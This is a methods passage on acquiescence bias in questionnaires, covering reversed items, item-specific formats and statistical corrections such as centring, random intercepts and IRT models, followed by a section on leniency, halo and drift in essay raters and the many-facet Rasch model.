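Reversed items only work if people read them correctly. In *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed Likert items* (2008), Swain, Weathers and Niedrich counted how often respondents chose the same side of the midpoint for an item and its reversal. Across four experiments and some published data, the average was about 20%, twice the level that was a problem in earlier simulations. Some of these respondents were presumably yea-sayers, and some may have had a good reason for their answers.

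An older experiment avoided this uncertainty by using questions with known answers. In *Controlling Acquiescence Response Bias by Item Reversals* (1981), Schriesheim and Hill used items from a leadership questionnaire to describe a fictitious manager. They gave the description to 150 business students, who then filled in the questionnaire about the manager. The questionnaire had three versions, with items that were all positive, all negative or mixed. Accuracy differed significantly between the versions, and they concluded that reversing items to control acquiescence may make the answers less accurate. The result is especially relevant to graders because the students were judging somebody else from a text rather than describing themselves.

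When people answer reversed items wrongly, the difficulty of the items may matter more, relative to inattention, than researchers had assumed. Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters (2018) reached this conclusion in *Misresponse to survey questions* by tracking eye movements. A respondent who overlooks a reversal, such as a "not", should spend no extra time on the item, while one who finds it difficult should look longer and still get it wrong. Mayerl and Giehl's results point the same way. In their German telephone survey, 379 people answered four items about healthy eating, two of them reversed, and the scale had acceptable reliability and validity only when people answered quickly. If carelessness were the main problem, the quick answers should have been worse. However, quick answers also depended on the order of the questions, which can make answers look more consistent than they are.

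Questionnaire designers often advise against negations, but antonyms may be no better. In a slide presentation with the same title as the 2018 paper, Baumgartner reports how strongly four items reflected extraversion, ignoring the direction of keying. The values were 1.17 for "talkative", 0.75 for "not talkative", 0.45 for "not quiet" and 0.36 for "quiet". On average, replacing "talkative" with "quiet" weakened the link by 0.55, probably because quietness is not quite the opposite of extraversion. Adding "not" weakened it by 0.17, which was not distinguishable from zero. This is only one set of items, but it shows that avoiding "not" can produce a worse item.

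*Reversed Item Bias*, by Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert (2013), is the most detailed attempt to separate the causes. They distinguished acquiescence from a narrow form of carelessness, in which people assume that an item points the same way as the items before it. They also looked for confirmation bias. A person asked whether they are talkative will recall occasions when they talked a lot, and those memories may then influence their answer about being quiet. Both answers can lean in the direction of the first item even when they are consistent with each other.

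In Weijters and colleagues' first experiment, 306 British participants rated four statements about self-esteem, two of them reverse-keyed, on a seven-point scale. Each person also rated 48 unrelated statements, and the researchers used the average of those ratings to measure acquiescence. They randomly varied whether a forward or a reverse item came first. They also varied whether the two kinds of item alternated, came in blocks (four of one kind and then two of the other), or were scattered among the unrelated statements.

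Their published covariances illustrate the additive model. In the blocked arrangement, the covariance averaged 2.09 for two items keyed in the same direction and −1.31 for two keyed in opposite directions. In the model, the first figure is the trait variance plus the bias variance, and the second is the bias variance minus the trait variance. Half their sum gives a bias variance of 0.39, compared with a trait variance of 1.70. The same calculation gives a bias variance of 0.17 when the items alternated and 0.10 when they were scattered.

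A general tendency to agree should not depend on how the items are arranged, so the extra variance in the blocked version probably came from carelessness. The average bias was close to zero in all three arrangements, so these respondents did not lean towards "agree" as a group, although individuals leaned one way or the other. However, scattering the items raised the share of variance specific to single items, much of it random error, from 10–13% in the blocked version to 26–30%.

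In the second experiment, 595 Americans were given six items about optimism, 16 unrelated statements, and a trick item that told them to leave it blank. Only 4.2% answered the trick item. Answering it and agreeing with the unrelated statements both predicted contradictory answers about optimism, but together they explained less than 2% of the variance in those answers. Inconsistency that neither measure explained accounted for another 6% to 8%. The effect of arrangement on carelessness did not reappear, perhaps because so few people were careless.

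The evidence for confirmation bias was weak. Starting with a reversed item lowered reported self-esteem by about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale, a barely significant difference, and had no effect on reported optimism.

These experiments suggest that b is a poor measure of acquiescence in the strict sense. It captures anything that pushes a person's forward and reverse answers in the same direction, and a general tendency to agree was a small part of that. The tendency's true share is probably larger than it appeared, because the unrelated statements in the second experiment measured it rather unreliably. People also have settled views about their own self-esteem and optimism, and Weijters and colleagues expect acquiescence to matter more when respondents are unsure or the items are vague.

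Another difficulty is that b may differ between forward and reversed items. *Measuring single constructs by single items* lists equal acquiescence as one of several "improbable assumptions" that must hold for balanced scales to remove the bias completely. In Vigil-Colet and colleagues' data, reversed items attracted almost twice as much acquiescence as forward ones. If b is 0.4 on the forward items and 0.8 on the reversed items, a balanced score comes out 0.2 points too low, which is half the size of the 0.4-point error from using the forward items alone.

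Weijters and colleagues argue against dropping reversed items, which some researchers have concluded would be simpler, because the biases would remain but become impossible to see. They recommend scattering a scale's items among unrelated ones or, where that is impractical, alternating forward and reversed items. They also warn against putting a reversed item after a long run of forward ones. Weijters and Baumgartner, in *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*, also favour continuing to use reversed items, but cautiously.

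Vigil-Colet and colleagues found that their mixed questionnaire had a much less clear structure than the version with only forward items. After they removed acquiescence statistically, the two were about equally good. They consider a mixed questionnaire without this correction the worst choice. That is too harsh if the researcher only needs a total score, because a balanced total already cancels most of the bias. Their advice applies to studies of how the items relate to one another, where the bias remains.

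### Offering the answers themselves

People can only acquiesce if there is a statement to agree with. A researcher can ask people to rate their health as "excellent", "very good", "good", "fair" or "bad" instead of asking whether they agree that "My overall health is excellent". Survey researchers call this an item-specific question, because its response options would make no sense for most other questions.

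Item-specific questions also involve fewer steps than agree-disagree statements. Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions*, use the example of a respondent who thinks medical researchers work "pretty hard" to keep participants' information private. Given options from "not at all hard" to "extremely hard", this person only has to find the nearest one. Given the statement that researchers work "extremely hard", the person has to compare "pretty hard" with "extremely hard" and then decide whether the difference amounts to disagreement. The person could reasonably agree because the two are close, or disagree because "pretty hard" falls short of "extremely hard".

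People at opposite ends of a scale can even disagree with the same item. Saris and colleagues point out that someone might reject "I am generally a happy person" because they are unhappy, or because they are always happy and "generally" is too weak. A reversed item would not solve this problem, which is unrelated to a preference for "agree".

Saris and colleagues compared the formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey. Respondents answered each question twice, about an hour apart, and the researchers randomly assigned them to different formats for the repeat. This let the researchers estimate each format's quality, which is the share of the variance in the answers that comes from the opinion itself rather than from random error or a person's habits with that format. The table gives the range of average quality across the questions in each experiment.

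| Topic | Countries | Item-specific | Agree-disagree or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients (two of three questions) | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.18–0.40 |
| The respondent's job | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 |
| How many immigrants to admit | 23 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

The table leaves out the third question about doctors, whether they keep the whole truth from their patients. The item-specific version had a quality of 0.21, while a version asking people to agree or disagree that doctors "usually" do so reached 0.48. Saris and colleagues suspect that most people do not know the answer, in which case better answer options would not help.

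The other differences are large, but they do not measure the effect of acquiescence. The job experiment used a scale from "not at all true" to "very true", and its lower quality came from random error, not from a consistent habit. In the immigration experiments, consistent habits in answering the agree-disagree format accounted for most of the loss in quality. These could include acquiescence, but also stable differences in how people interpret "strongly agree". Timing also mattered, since the same item-specific question about admitting immigrants had a quality of 0.85 to 0.89 in the main questionnaire and about 0.76 when people answered it again later. The agree-disagree questions also came later, so the 0.76 is the fairer comparison, and it is still much higher than their quality.

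The experiment on doctors also suggests that reversing an item can lower its quality. For the two questions in the table, agree-disagree statements with "usually" had a quality of 0.37 to 0.40, while the versions with "rarely" had a quality of 0.18 to 0.20. Adding more answer options did not help. For the effects of immigration, quality was 0.44 to 0.47 with five agree-disagree options and 0.21 to 0.32 with eleven.

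Other studies are less one-sided. Dykema and colleagues reviewed 20 experiments that compared the two formats. Three found higher validity for item-specific questions, six found no consistent difference and none found higher validity for agree-disagree questions. Five found higher reliability for item-specific questions, two for agree-disagree questions and two found no difference. Four found more acquiescence with agree-disagree questions, and four found no consistent difference. Many of these experiments changed several features at once, such as the order of the options, so it is hard to tell which change caused any difference in the results.

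Dykema and colleagues still recommend item-specific questions for most purposes, and on balance the results support this recommendation. These questions take more work to write and can be harder to use in an interview, where respondents have to remember a new set of options for each question. Switching formats in a long-running survey would also break the comparison with earlier years. In those cases Saris and colleagues would keep the agree-disagree questions and account for the effect of the format in the statistical analysis.

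## Statistical correction for acquiescence

Researchers who cannot change the questionnaire can try to remove acquiescence from the answers afterwards. All the methods rely on contradictory answers, such as agreement with both a statement and its opposite. They differ in what they assume about the bias, and some leave a person's total score unchanged.

### Subtracting each person's average

The simplest correction is to subtract a person's average answer from each of their answers. In *True or False?*, Primi, De Fruyt and colleagues (2019) used it with 12,987 pupils at 425 public schools in the Brazilian state of São Paulo. The pupils rated statements about themselves from 1 ("not at all like me") to 5 ("completely like me"). The questionnaire contained 54 pairs of opposite statements, such as "I like artistic activities" and "I find art boring and useless", spread over five broad traits.

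The researchers first averaged each pupil's 108 answers to these items without flipping any of them. A pupil who uses the scale evenly answers a pair with 5 and 1, 4 and 2, or 3 and 3, so the average should be 3. A higher average indicates yea-saying. They then subtracted the average from every answer, and only after that flipped the reverse-keyed items by changing their sign:

corrected answer = answer − person's average over the opposite pairs

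Ben, the invented yea-sayer, answered 4, 5, 4 and 4, an average of 4.25. Centring subtracts this average from each answer, leaving −0.25, 0.75, −0.25 and −0.25. Flipping the last two gives a mean of 0.25, or 3.25 on the original scale. The balanced scale gives him the same score without centring, because the bias already cancels in a balanced total. Centring therefore never changes anyone's total on a balanced scale, but it does change single answers, scores from an unbalanced set of items, and the correlations between items.

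The pupils' average was 2.92, so as a group they leaned very slightly towards disagreeing, but individuals differed a good deal (the standard deviation was 0.35).

Centring assumes the pairs are real opposites, which "I am tall" and "I am short" are not. It also assumes the bias is equally strong on every item, and it needs enough pairs for random errors to cancel. If one of Ben's four answers is a point too high, his average rises by 0.25, but the same error among 108 answers raises it by less than 0.01.

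Researchers sometimes extend the correction to items that have no opposites. Primi, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills*, did this with questions such as "How well can you learn new things?", since it makes little sense to ask pupils how well they *cannot* do something. They subtracted each pupil's average on the paired statements from the answers to these questions too. That is reasonable only if pupils who agree too readily with statements also overrate their abilities by the same amount, and the overrating could easily come from overconfidence instead.

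Among the 12,987 pupils, centring made the five traits much easier to identify. Before centring, Primi and colleagues could not find a clear factor for open-mindedness, and the forward and reverse halves of the five scales had an average correlation of only 0.26 after the reverse halves were flipped. Centring raised the correlation to 0.70, but part of that increase comes from the arithmetic. If the average used for centring had come from a single scale, the two corrected halves of that scale would have been exact mirror images whatever the items measured. Averaging over five scales weakens this effect but does not remove it.

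### When every statement points the same way

*Agree to agree* (Swatton, 2024) compares two British surveys that measure left-wing and right-wing views. Both include the statement "There is one law for the rich and one for the poor". Every statement on the British Social Attitudes scale is left-wing, including "Ordinary working people do not get their fair share of the nation's wealth". The British Election Study drops the "do not" from that statement, which makes it right-wing.

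A committed socialist and a moderate yea-sayer would both agree with the two statements in the first survey, so their answers would not distinguish them. In the second survey, the socialist would reject the claim that working people get their fair share, but the yea-sayer would accept it.

The same problem appears in the statistics for a whole sample. In the additive model, the covariance of two forward-keyed items is the trait variance plus the bias variance. If the covariance is 1.0, the trait variance could be 1.0 and the bias variance zero, or they could be 0.6 and 0.4, and more respondents or more forward-keyed items would not distinguish these cases. A reverse-keyed item would, because its covariance with the forward-keyed items is the bias variance minus the trait variance. If that covariance is −0.6, the bias variance must be 0.2 and the trait variance 0.8.

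As expected, the public appeared more left-wing in the one-directional survey, even though interviewers conducted both surveys in person and at almost the same time. The two scales also differ in some of their other statements, so acquiescence may not explain the whole gap.

Statistical software may still report an acquiescence factor for a one-directional scale. Swatton distinguishes between statistical identification, which means that the model's equations have a unique solution, and empirical identification, which means that the solution captures acquiescence. Empirical identification is impossible without contradictory answers, so he adds items from the same survey that make such answers possible. When he tried this on a 2018 internet survey with one-directional scales, the corrected scores looked more like those from balanced scales. The remedy requires that the survey contain suitable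 items and that people acquiesce to them as they do to the original ones.

### Style factors and random intercepts

Researchers use factor analysis to explain the correlations among many items with a few unobserved variables, called factors. A loading is the strength of the link between a factor and an item. To model acquiescence, researchers add a style factor that shifts every answer towards "agree", whichever way the item is keyed.

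Billiet and McClendon (2000), in *Modeling Acquiescence in Measurement Models for Two Balanced Sets of Items*, look for one style factor behind at least two independent concepts, each measured with its own balanced set of items. Suppose a survey measures attitudes to immigration and trust in politicians, and the two attitudes have a covariance of 0.2 while the style has a variance of 0.1. An item from one scale and an item from the other will have a covariance of 0.3 if they are keyed in the same direction and −0.1 if they are keyed in opposite directions. Averaging these two values cancels out the covariance between the attitudes and leaves 0.1, the variance of the style.

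The second scale helps distinguish acquiescence from flaws in the first scale. Poorly chosen "opposites" may make people seem to contradict themselves on one scale, but would not explain why the same people also agree too much on an unrelated topic. Carelessness could still explain both, since some people tick the same box throughout. The method assumes that the tendency to agree carries over from one topic to the other and is unrelated to either attitude.

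Maydeu-Olivares and Coffman proposed a model that works with a single scale, in *Random intercept item factor analysis* (2006). An ordinary factor model has an intercept for each item, which is the answer expected from a person with an average level of the trait, and it is the same for everyone. In the random-intercept model it varies from person to person:

answer of person *j* to item *i* = μᵢ + ζⱼ + λᵢfⱼ + eᵢⱼ

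Here μᵢ is the average answer to the item, fⱼ is the person's trait, λᵢ is the item's loading on that trait, and eᵢⱼ is random error. The new term, ζⱼ (zeta), is the person's shift towards "agree". If it is 0.5, all of that person's expected answers are half a point higher. This is the additive model, except that items can now differ in how strongly they reflect the trait. Including ζⱼ is equivalent to adding a style factor with the same loading on every item, so the researcher estimates only one more quantity, the variance of ζ.

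The model needs reverse-keyed items and a shift that is equal across items and unrelated to the trait. The shift must also differ between respondents, since the item averages absorb any shift that everyone shares. Even when it does, a short scale may contain too little information. In simulations by Nieto and colleagues, the model converged in only about 30% of runs when the scale was short and the inconsistent respondents got a tenth of the items wrong. They take such a failure as a sign that there is little to correct.

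The assumption that acquiescence shifts all items equally is doubtful, because Vigil-Colet and colleagues found almost twice as much acquiescence on reversed items as on forward ones. However, violating this assumption seems to do little harm. In *Comparing Methods for Modeling Acquiescence in Multidimensional Partially Balanced Scales*, De la Fuente and Abad (2020) simulated questionnaires in which about two-thirds of the items were forward-keyed. The estimated trait scores correlated 0.925 with the true ones when acquiescence affected all items equally, and 0.918 when the style loadings of forward and reversed items differed by 0.2.

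Weak reversed items did more damage, with the correlation falling from 0.939 to 0.902 when their trait loadings were lowered from 0.7 to 0.5. De la Fuente and Abad also tried a more flexible method that estimates how strongly acquiescence affects each item. With that method, the same change reduced the correlation from 0.940 to 0.862. The flexible method starts from a balanced subset of items and relies on the trait cancelling out within that subset, but the trait no longer cancels out when the reversed items are weaker.

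A good fit does not show that ζ is acquiescence, because a model without ζ can fit about as well. Petrowski, Duhm and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)*, gave 2,522 German adults four statements about whether people control their own lives. Two attribute outcomes to the person ("If I work hard, I will succeed") and two to outside forces ("Fate often gets in the way of my plans"). The researchers compared three models by their RMSEA, a measure of misfit on which values below about 0.08 are usually acceptable. The RMSEA was 0.291 with a single trait, 0.069 with two separate traits, and 0.070 with one trait and a random intercept.

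Petrowski and colleagues prefer the random intercept because one trait is a simpler theory than two, and they regard their suspicion of acquiescence as confirmed. That conclusion is too strong, because the two models fit equally well and are equally complex statistically. A person can sincerely believe both that hard work leads to success and that fate often interferes. A second balanced scale on another subject, as Billiet and McClendon recommend, would help distinguish acquiescence from sincere agreement.

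### Item-response versions

The models so far treat answers from 1 to 5 like readings on a ruler. That makes little sense for yes/no questions, where nobody's answer can rise by half a point. Item-response models describe the probability of each answer instead. For a yes/no item, a simple version is:

log-odds of "yes" = c + k × a × θ + b

The log-odds is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Here c reflects how readily people say yes to the item, and a is the item's discrimination, or how strongly it reflects the trait. As before, k is the keying, θ the trait and b the person's tendency to agree. When b is 1, a 50% chance of "yes" rises to 73%, but a 95% chance rises only to 98%.

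Because the model estimates b instead of relying on it to cancel, the scale needs some forward and some reversed items, but not equal numbers of each. The other assumptions of the random-intercept model also apply. In *Controlling Acquiescence Bias with Multidimensional IRT Modeling*, Primi, Hauck-Filho and colleagues applied models of this kind to balanced and unbalanced scales. *True or False?* cites that work as evidence that fully balanced scales still tend to do better, including at predicting outside measures.

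Plieninger and Heck (2018), in *A new model for Acquiescence*, describe the process differently. In their model, an affirmative answer comes either from the trait or from acquiescence. For a yes/no item this gives:

probability of "yes" = s + (1 − s) × p

where s is the chance that acquiescence decides the answer and p is the chance of an honest "yes". If s is 0.3, a person who would honestly say yes 20% of the time does so 44% of the time, while someone at 90% rises only to 93%. Acquiescence here occasionally replaces an answer, whereas in the other models it nudges all of them. The difference matters most for people whose honest answer is usually "no".

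### Predicting marks and test results

Nobody knows real people's true scores, so researchers usually judge whether a correction improves the scores by checking how well they predict something that acquiescence cannot affect directly. Primi and colleagues used the pupils' results in standardised tests of language and mathematics. For each of the five traits, they calculated one score from only the forward-keyed items and another from only the reverse-keyed items. The table gives the average correlation with the test results.

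| | Forward items, raw | Forward items, corrected | Reverse items, raw | Reverse items, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The correction roughly doubled the correlations for the forward-keyed items and lowered them for the reverse-keyed ones. Both changes occur because pupils who acquiesce tend to do slightly worse in tests. Agreeing with forward-keyed items makes these pupils appear more conscientious or open-minded than they are, which hides part of the real link between these traits and achievement, while agreeing with reverse-keyed items makes them appear less so, which exaggerates the link. Cronbach had predicted in 1946 that acquiescence would make false statements more valid than true ones.

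Primi and colleagues suggest that researchers who want a short questionnaire to predict such outcomes might do better with only reversed items. That could work if prediction is all that matters, but the additional predictive power comes from acquiescence, so it is no advantage to a school that wants to know how conscientious its pupils are. The corrected figures are more trustworthy even where they are lower. The school could also use the total of a balanced scale.

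*Is Correcting for Acquiescence Increasing the External Validity of Personality Test Scores?* (Hernández-Dorado, Vigil-Colet and colleagues, 2021) reports smaller gains. Psychology students completed a balanced six-item scale of exam anxiety, and exam marks were available for 65 of them. Correction changed the correlation between anxiety and marks from −0.368 to −0.386, which is negligible in so small a group. In a second sample of 532 school students, correction strengthened every correlation between aggression and intelligence, but by varying amounts. The correlation with Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, went from −0.097 to −0.147, and the correlation with a numerical test went from −0.100 to −0.102.

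Hernández-Dorado and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew the true correlation between the trait and the outside measure, and looked at how far the estimates fell short of it. The number of items explained 38% of the variation in that shortfall, and the strength of the items' loadings explained another 14%. Whether they corrected for acquiescence explained 0.1%. On unbalanced scales with four items, the corrected estimates were worse than the uncorrected ones.

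These results don't contradict the Brazilian ones. The simulation had no scales keyed entirely in one direction, and at most three-quarters of a scale's items were keyed forward. It also assumed that acquiescence is unrelated to the outside measure, in which case it only adds noise. Among the Brazilian pupils, acquiescence was related to achievement, so it could distort the correlations in either direction. Correction seems most useful when the scale is badly unbalanced and acquiescence is related to what the researcher wants to predict.

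### Better fit, same scores

Simulations can also test the scores themselves, because the researcher knows how each simulated person would have answered without the bias. Nieto and colleagues simulated answers to balanced scales and made 40% of the respondents inconsistent through carelessness, difficulty in checking the items, or acquiescence. They analysed the answers with an ordinary one-trait model and a random-intercept model.

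The random intercept model fitted almost perfectly throughout, while the ordinary model fitted steadily worse as the number of wrong answers grew. Yet the random intercept model's trait scores were no more accurate. With acquiescence, the scores from both models correlated 0.95 on average with the uncontaminated scores. With difficult items, the average correlations were 0.89 for the random intercept model and 0.90 for the ordinary model, and with carelessness they were 0.90 and 0.93.

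Nieto and colleagues found a similar result in real data when they used conscientiousness to predict the grades of 329 Chilean university students. Adding a random intercept cut the RMSEA from 0.159 to 0.081, but the coefficient linking conscientiousness to grades barely changed, from 0.165 to 0.173.

Adding a random intercept can improve a model's fit while barely changing people's trait scores, because fit and scores depend on different things. Fit depends on how well the model reproduces the correlations among the items. Inconsistent respondents disturb those correlations, and the random intercept accounts for the disturbance with one extra variance parameter. A person's trait score depends mainly on the difference between their forward and reversed answers. On a balanced scale, a constant shift cancels out of that difference, so modelling the shift has little effect on the score.

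The remaining errors come from biases that do not shift every answer by the same amount. In Nieto and colleagues' earlier example, acquiescence raised a respondent's score from a true 14 to 24 on a ten-item scale with answers from 1 to 4. It added two points to each of the five forward items, which the respondent actually disagreed with, and nothing to the five reversed items, which the respondent already agreed with. The average answer is therefore one point too high, and centring subtracts one point from every item, but the total is still 24. The correction can show that the respondent agrees too much, but not that all the false agreement was on the forward items.

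Acquiescence of this kind is closer to Plieninger and Heck's model, in which it replaces some answers, than to the uniform shift in the random-intercept model. Nieto and colleagues' result therefore doesn't rule out that a model closer to the actual process would produce better scores. But no model could recover the score of someone who gets every item of one kind wrong, since either half of the answers could be the honest one.

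Nieto and colleagues still recommend the random intercept, because a researcher who leaves it out may mistake the poor fit for evidence of a second trait. They suspect it may also improve scores when a questionnaire measures several traits, which their simulations did not cover. They also advise against calling the extra factor "acquiescence" too quickly. When they simulated carelessness, the estimated response style of the inconsistent respondents rose with their true level of the trait, so a researcher could have mistaken part of the trait for a habit of agreeing.

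## Leniency and severity in human essay raters

Every correction for acquiescence relies on respondents contradicting themselves. A rater who passes a weak essay disagrees only with other readers, so researchers need evidence beyond that rater's marks to show that the pass was too generous. Whether a rater counts as lenient or severe therefore depends on the reference, which is usually an expert panel's marks or the average of the other raters' marks.

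Reversing a criterion distinguishes a lenient rater from a yea-sayer, as in the earlier example of the assistant's hidden instructions. If every criterion on a marking sheet describes something good, though, the two may tick the same boxes.

### Higher than what?

Psychologists have not always said what they measure leniency against. In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) reviewed more than 20 articles on ratings, most of them about job performance, and found conflicting definitions of leniency. Some authors called ratings lenient if they were higher than the person's performance warranted, others if their average was above the midpoint of the scale. The midpoint is easy to check, but using it assumes that average performance falls at the midpoint, and employers select and train staff to do better than that. The same objection applies to pupils whose teachers have prepared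 them for the rubric. A high average mark, like a grader's high yes rate, may mean that the work was good.

Researchers also measured leniency in different ways. Some compared the average rating with the midpoint of the scale, while others tested whether raters differed from one another. If half the raters are generous and half are harsh, the average may be at the midpoint even though the raters differ a great deal. If all of them are equally generous, the average is high but the raters do not differ. As Saal and colleagues point out, a test for differences between raters cannot rule out that everyone is marking too high.

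The choice of leniency measure can decide a study's result. The same three researchers had police sergeants rate their subordinates on two kinds of rating scale. One kind appeared less lenient when the researchers looked at average ratings or at differences between raters, but the other did when they looked at how far the ratings bunched towards the top of the scale.

### Halo, central tendency and drift

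Several other habits can distort marks, and some raise the average as leniency does. In the invented example below, four raters mark the same six essays on a scale from 1 to 6, in the order shown.

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 | Essay 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Fred | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Grace | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
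| Hugo | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Irene | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4.0 |

Fred is uniformly lenient, so subtracting one point from all his marks would correct them. Grace shows central tendency, a reluctance to use the ends of the scale. Her average is correct, but she marks weak essays too high and strong ones too low. Hugo also bunches his marks, but near the top of the scale. Saal and colleagues would call this restriction of range and keep "central tendency" for bunching around the midpoint. Subtracting a constant from Hugo's marks would lower his average but would not restore the differences between essays that he failed to record.

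Irene shows drift, agreeing with the panel on the first three essays and then marking a point too high. Her average would suggest a rater half as lenient as Fred, although she was not half a point too generous on any essay. In *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, Quellmalz (1980) uses "rater drift" for a gradual departure from the agreed criteria within a scoring session, and "scale instability" for changes in how raters apply the criteria between sessions.

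Halo is not in the table because detecting it requires marks on at least two criteria. A rater impressed by an essay's fluent style may also give it an undeserved high mark for organisation. The same habit lowers marks on a poor essay. Halo therefore produces wrongful passes mainly on single faults in otherwise good work, while leniency produces them on good and bad essays alike. If most of the essays are good, it will be hard to distinguish halo from leniency using the average mark.

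High correlations between scores on different criteria are usually taken as a sign of halo, but they can also arise because people who organise their essays well often write good sentences too. Saal and colleagues also cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who distinguish between an overall impression that only helps a rater interpret ambiguous evidence and one that changes the rater's judgment even when the evidence is sufficient. They argue that only an experiment can demonstrate the second, stronger effect.

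Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, warn that a grading system's scores can correlate well with human marks on ten separate aspects of writing simply by tracking overall proficiency. Engelhard (1994), in *Examining Rater Errors in the Assessment of Written Composition with a Many-Faceted Rasch Model*, analysed marks for 264 compositions from a writing test for eighth-grade pupils in the US state of Georgia. The 15 raters differed significantly in severity, two showed signs of a halo effect, and about 80% of the marks fell in the two middle categories of the scale.

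### The many-facet Rasch model

Engelhard's method is the standard way to separate a rater's severity from the quality of the essays. It extends a model for test questions by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, and John Michael Linacre set out the extended version in 1989. A facet is anything that systematically affects the marks, such as the writers, the criteria or the raters. The model is:

log-odds of mark *k* rather than mark *k* − 1 = θ − β − α − τₖ

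- θ (theta) is the quality of the work, or the writer's proficiency.
- β (beta) is the difficulty of the criterion or task.
- α (alpha) is the rater's severity. It has a minus sign because a severe rater lowers the chance of the higher mark. A lenient rater has a negative α, which raises it.
- τₖ (tau) is the extra difficulty of the step from mark *k* − 1 to mark *k*.

All four quantities are in logits, the units of log-odds, so one extra logit of severity exactly offsets one extra logit of quality.

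With a pass/fail mark there is only one step, and its difficulty can form part of β:

log-odds of a pass = θ − β − α

If a lenient rater with severity −0.5 judges an essay of quality 1 on a criterion of difficulty 0, the log-odds of a pass are 1 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the pass probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. For a severe rater with severity +0.5, the log-odds are 0.5 and the probability is about 0.62. Severity matters less when the essay's quality is far above or below the criterion's difficulty. For an essay of quality 4, the same two raters have pass probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.97.

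This formula closely resembles the item-response model of acquiescence in the previous section, in which a term b raised the log-odds of "yes". If every criterion describes something good, a rater with a severity of −0.5 and a yea-sayer with a b of +0.5 have identical probabilities, and no analysis of their marks can distinguish them. A reversed criterion, which describes a fault, can separate the two. If a neutral rater passes the essay above with a probability of 0.73, that rater should report the corresponding fault with a probability of 0.27. The lenient rater should report it with a probability of 0.18, and the yea-sayer with a probability of 0.38.

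### Linking the raters

A pass rate alone does not reveal a rater's severity. The lenient rater in the example would pass 62% of quality-0 essays, and the severe rater would pass the same share of quality-1 essays. If the raters mark different essays, nobody can tell from their pass rates whether a rater is lenient with weak essays or severe with better ones.

Having both raters mark the same essays solves this problem. For an essay of quality 1, their log-odds are 1.5 and 0.5, a difference of 1.0. For an essay of quality 3, they are 3.5 and 2.5, and the difference is still 1.0. Essay quality cancels, leaving only the difference in severity. Because each verdict is only a pass or fail, estimating this difference well takes many shared essays.

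Raters can also be linked through a third person. If Ann and Bob have marked some of the same essays, and so have Bob and Carol, the model can compare Ann with Carol. The design has to connect every pair of raters, either directly or through a chain like this. In *The Analysis of Rater Effects*, a tutorial from the Australian research organisation ACER, 16 raters mark 8,296 pupils' scripts, with two raters for each script, so each possible pair shares about 69 scripts on average.

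Comparisons between raters can depend on very few essays, as in a writing exam in German as a foreign language that Thomas Eckes analysed in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009). Two trained raters marked each of 307 essays, but their pairings split the panel into three separate groups, one with only two members. To connect the groups, another rater marked two essays from the workload of each of the 17 others. The comparison between the smallest group and the rest of the panel therefore depends on one person's marks for at most four essays.

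### Leniency that everyone shares

Even a perfectly linked design shows only how raters differ from one another. Add the same constant c to the quality of every essay and to the severity of every rater:

(θ + c) − β − (α + c) = θ − β − α

The constant cancels, so every predicted probability stays the same and the model fits the marks exactly as well as before.

In the pass/fail example, an essay of quality 1 met raters with severities of −0.5 and +0.5. Setting c = −1 changes the quality to 0 and the severities to −1.5 and −0.5, but the pass probabilities are still 0.82 and 0.62. The same probabilities therefore fit both a fairly good essay with one lenient and one severe rater and a borderline essay with two lenient raters. Adding essays or raters would not show which account is right, because c would still cancel. If a panel consists of two unconnected groups, each group has its own unknown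 constant.

Researchers usually set the average severity of the raters to zero, as Eckes did. "Lenient" then means more lenient than the panel's average member, so a panel in which everyone is too generous will still show an average severity of zero. Eckes notes in a footnote that benchmark marks or an anchoring procedure can correct for the severity of a whole group.

An anchor is a set of essays whose quality the researcher takes from a trusted source. If experts have placed the essay in the example at 0, the severities must be −1.5 and −0.5. The experts now set the zero point, so if they are generous too, a rater who is equally generous will count as neutral.

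Contradictory answers to a balanced questionnaire can show, without outside help, that a whole group leans towards "agree". Essay ratings can't be checked this way, because an essay has no opposite that should get the opposite mark.

### How much trained raters differ

The 18 raters in the German exam differed widely in severity, although all were specialists whom the test organisation had trained and monitored. On a scale where the average rater is zero, the most severe was at 2.40 logits and the most lenient at −2.24. Suppose an average rater is equally likely to give an essay either of two adjacent levels. Given a choice between those two levels, the most lenient rater would pick the higher one about 90% of the time and the most severe about 8% of the time.

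Average marks hid some of these differences. One rater gave an average mark of 3.45 on the exam's scale from 2 to 5 and another gave 3.48, but the first had received better essays. The model puts the first rater's severity at 1.83 logits, among the most severe on the panel, and the second's at −1.02, well on the lenient side.

Agreement between raters was also misleading. Two raters agreed on 12 of the 20 essays they shared and never differed by more than one level, one of the best results in the panel, but they were the two most severe of the 18 raters. One of them agreed with a lenient colleague on only five of the 21 essays they shared. The lenient colleague never gave the lower mark, and the two ranked the essays fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.66. Eckes calls this the agreement–accuracy paradox, because raters can agree closely and both be wrong. He had no outside standard,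 so he can show only that the two severe raters were harsh compared with the rest of the panel.

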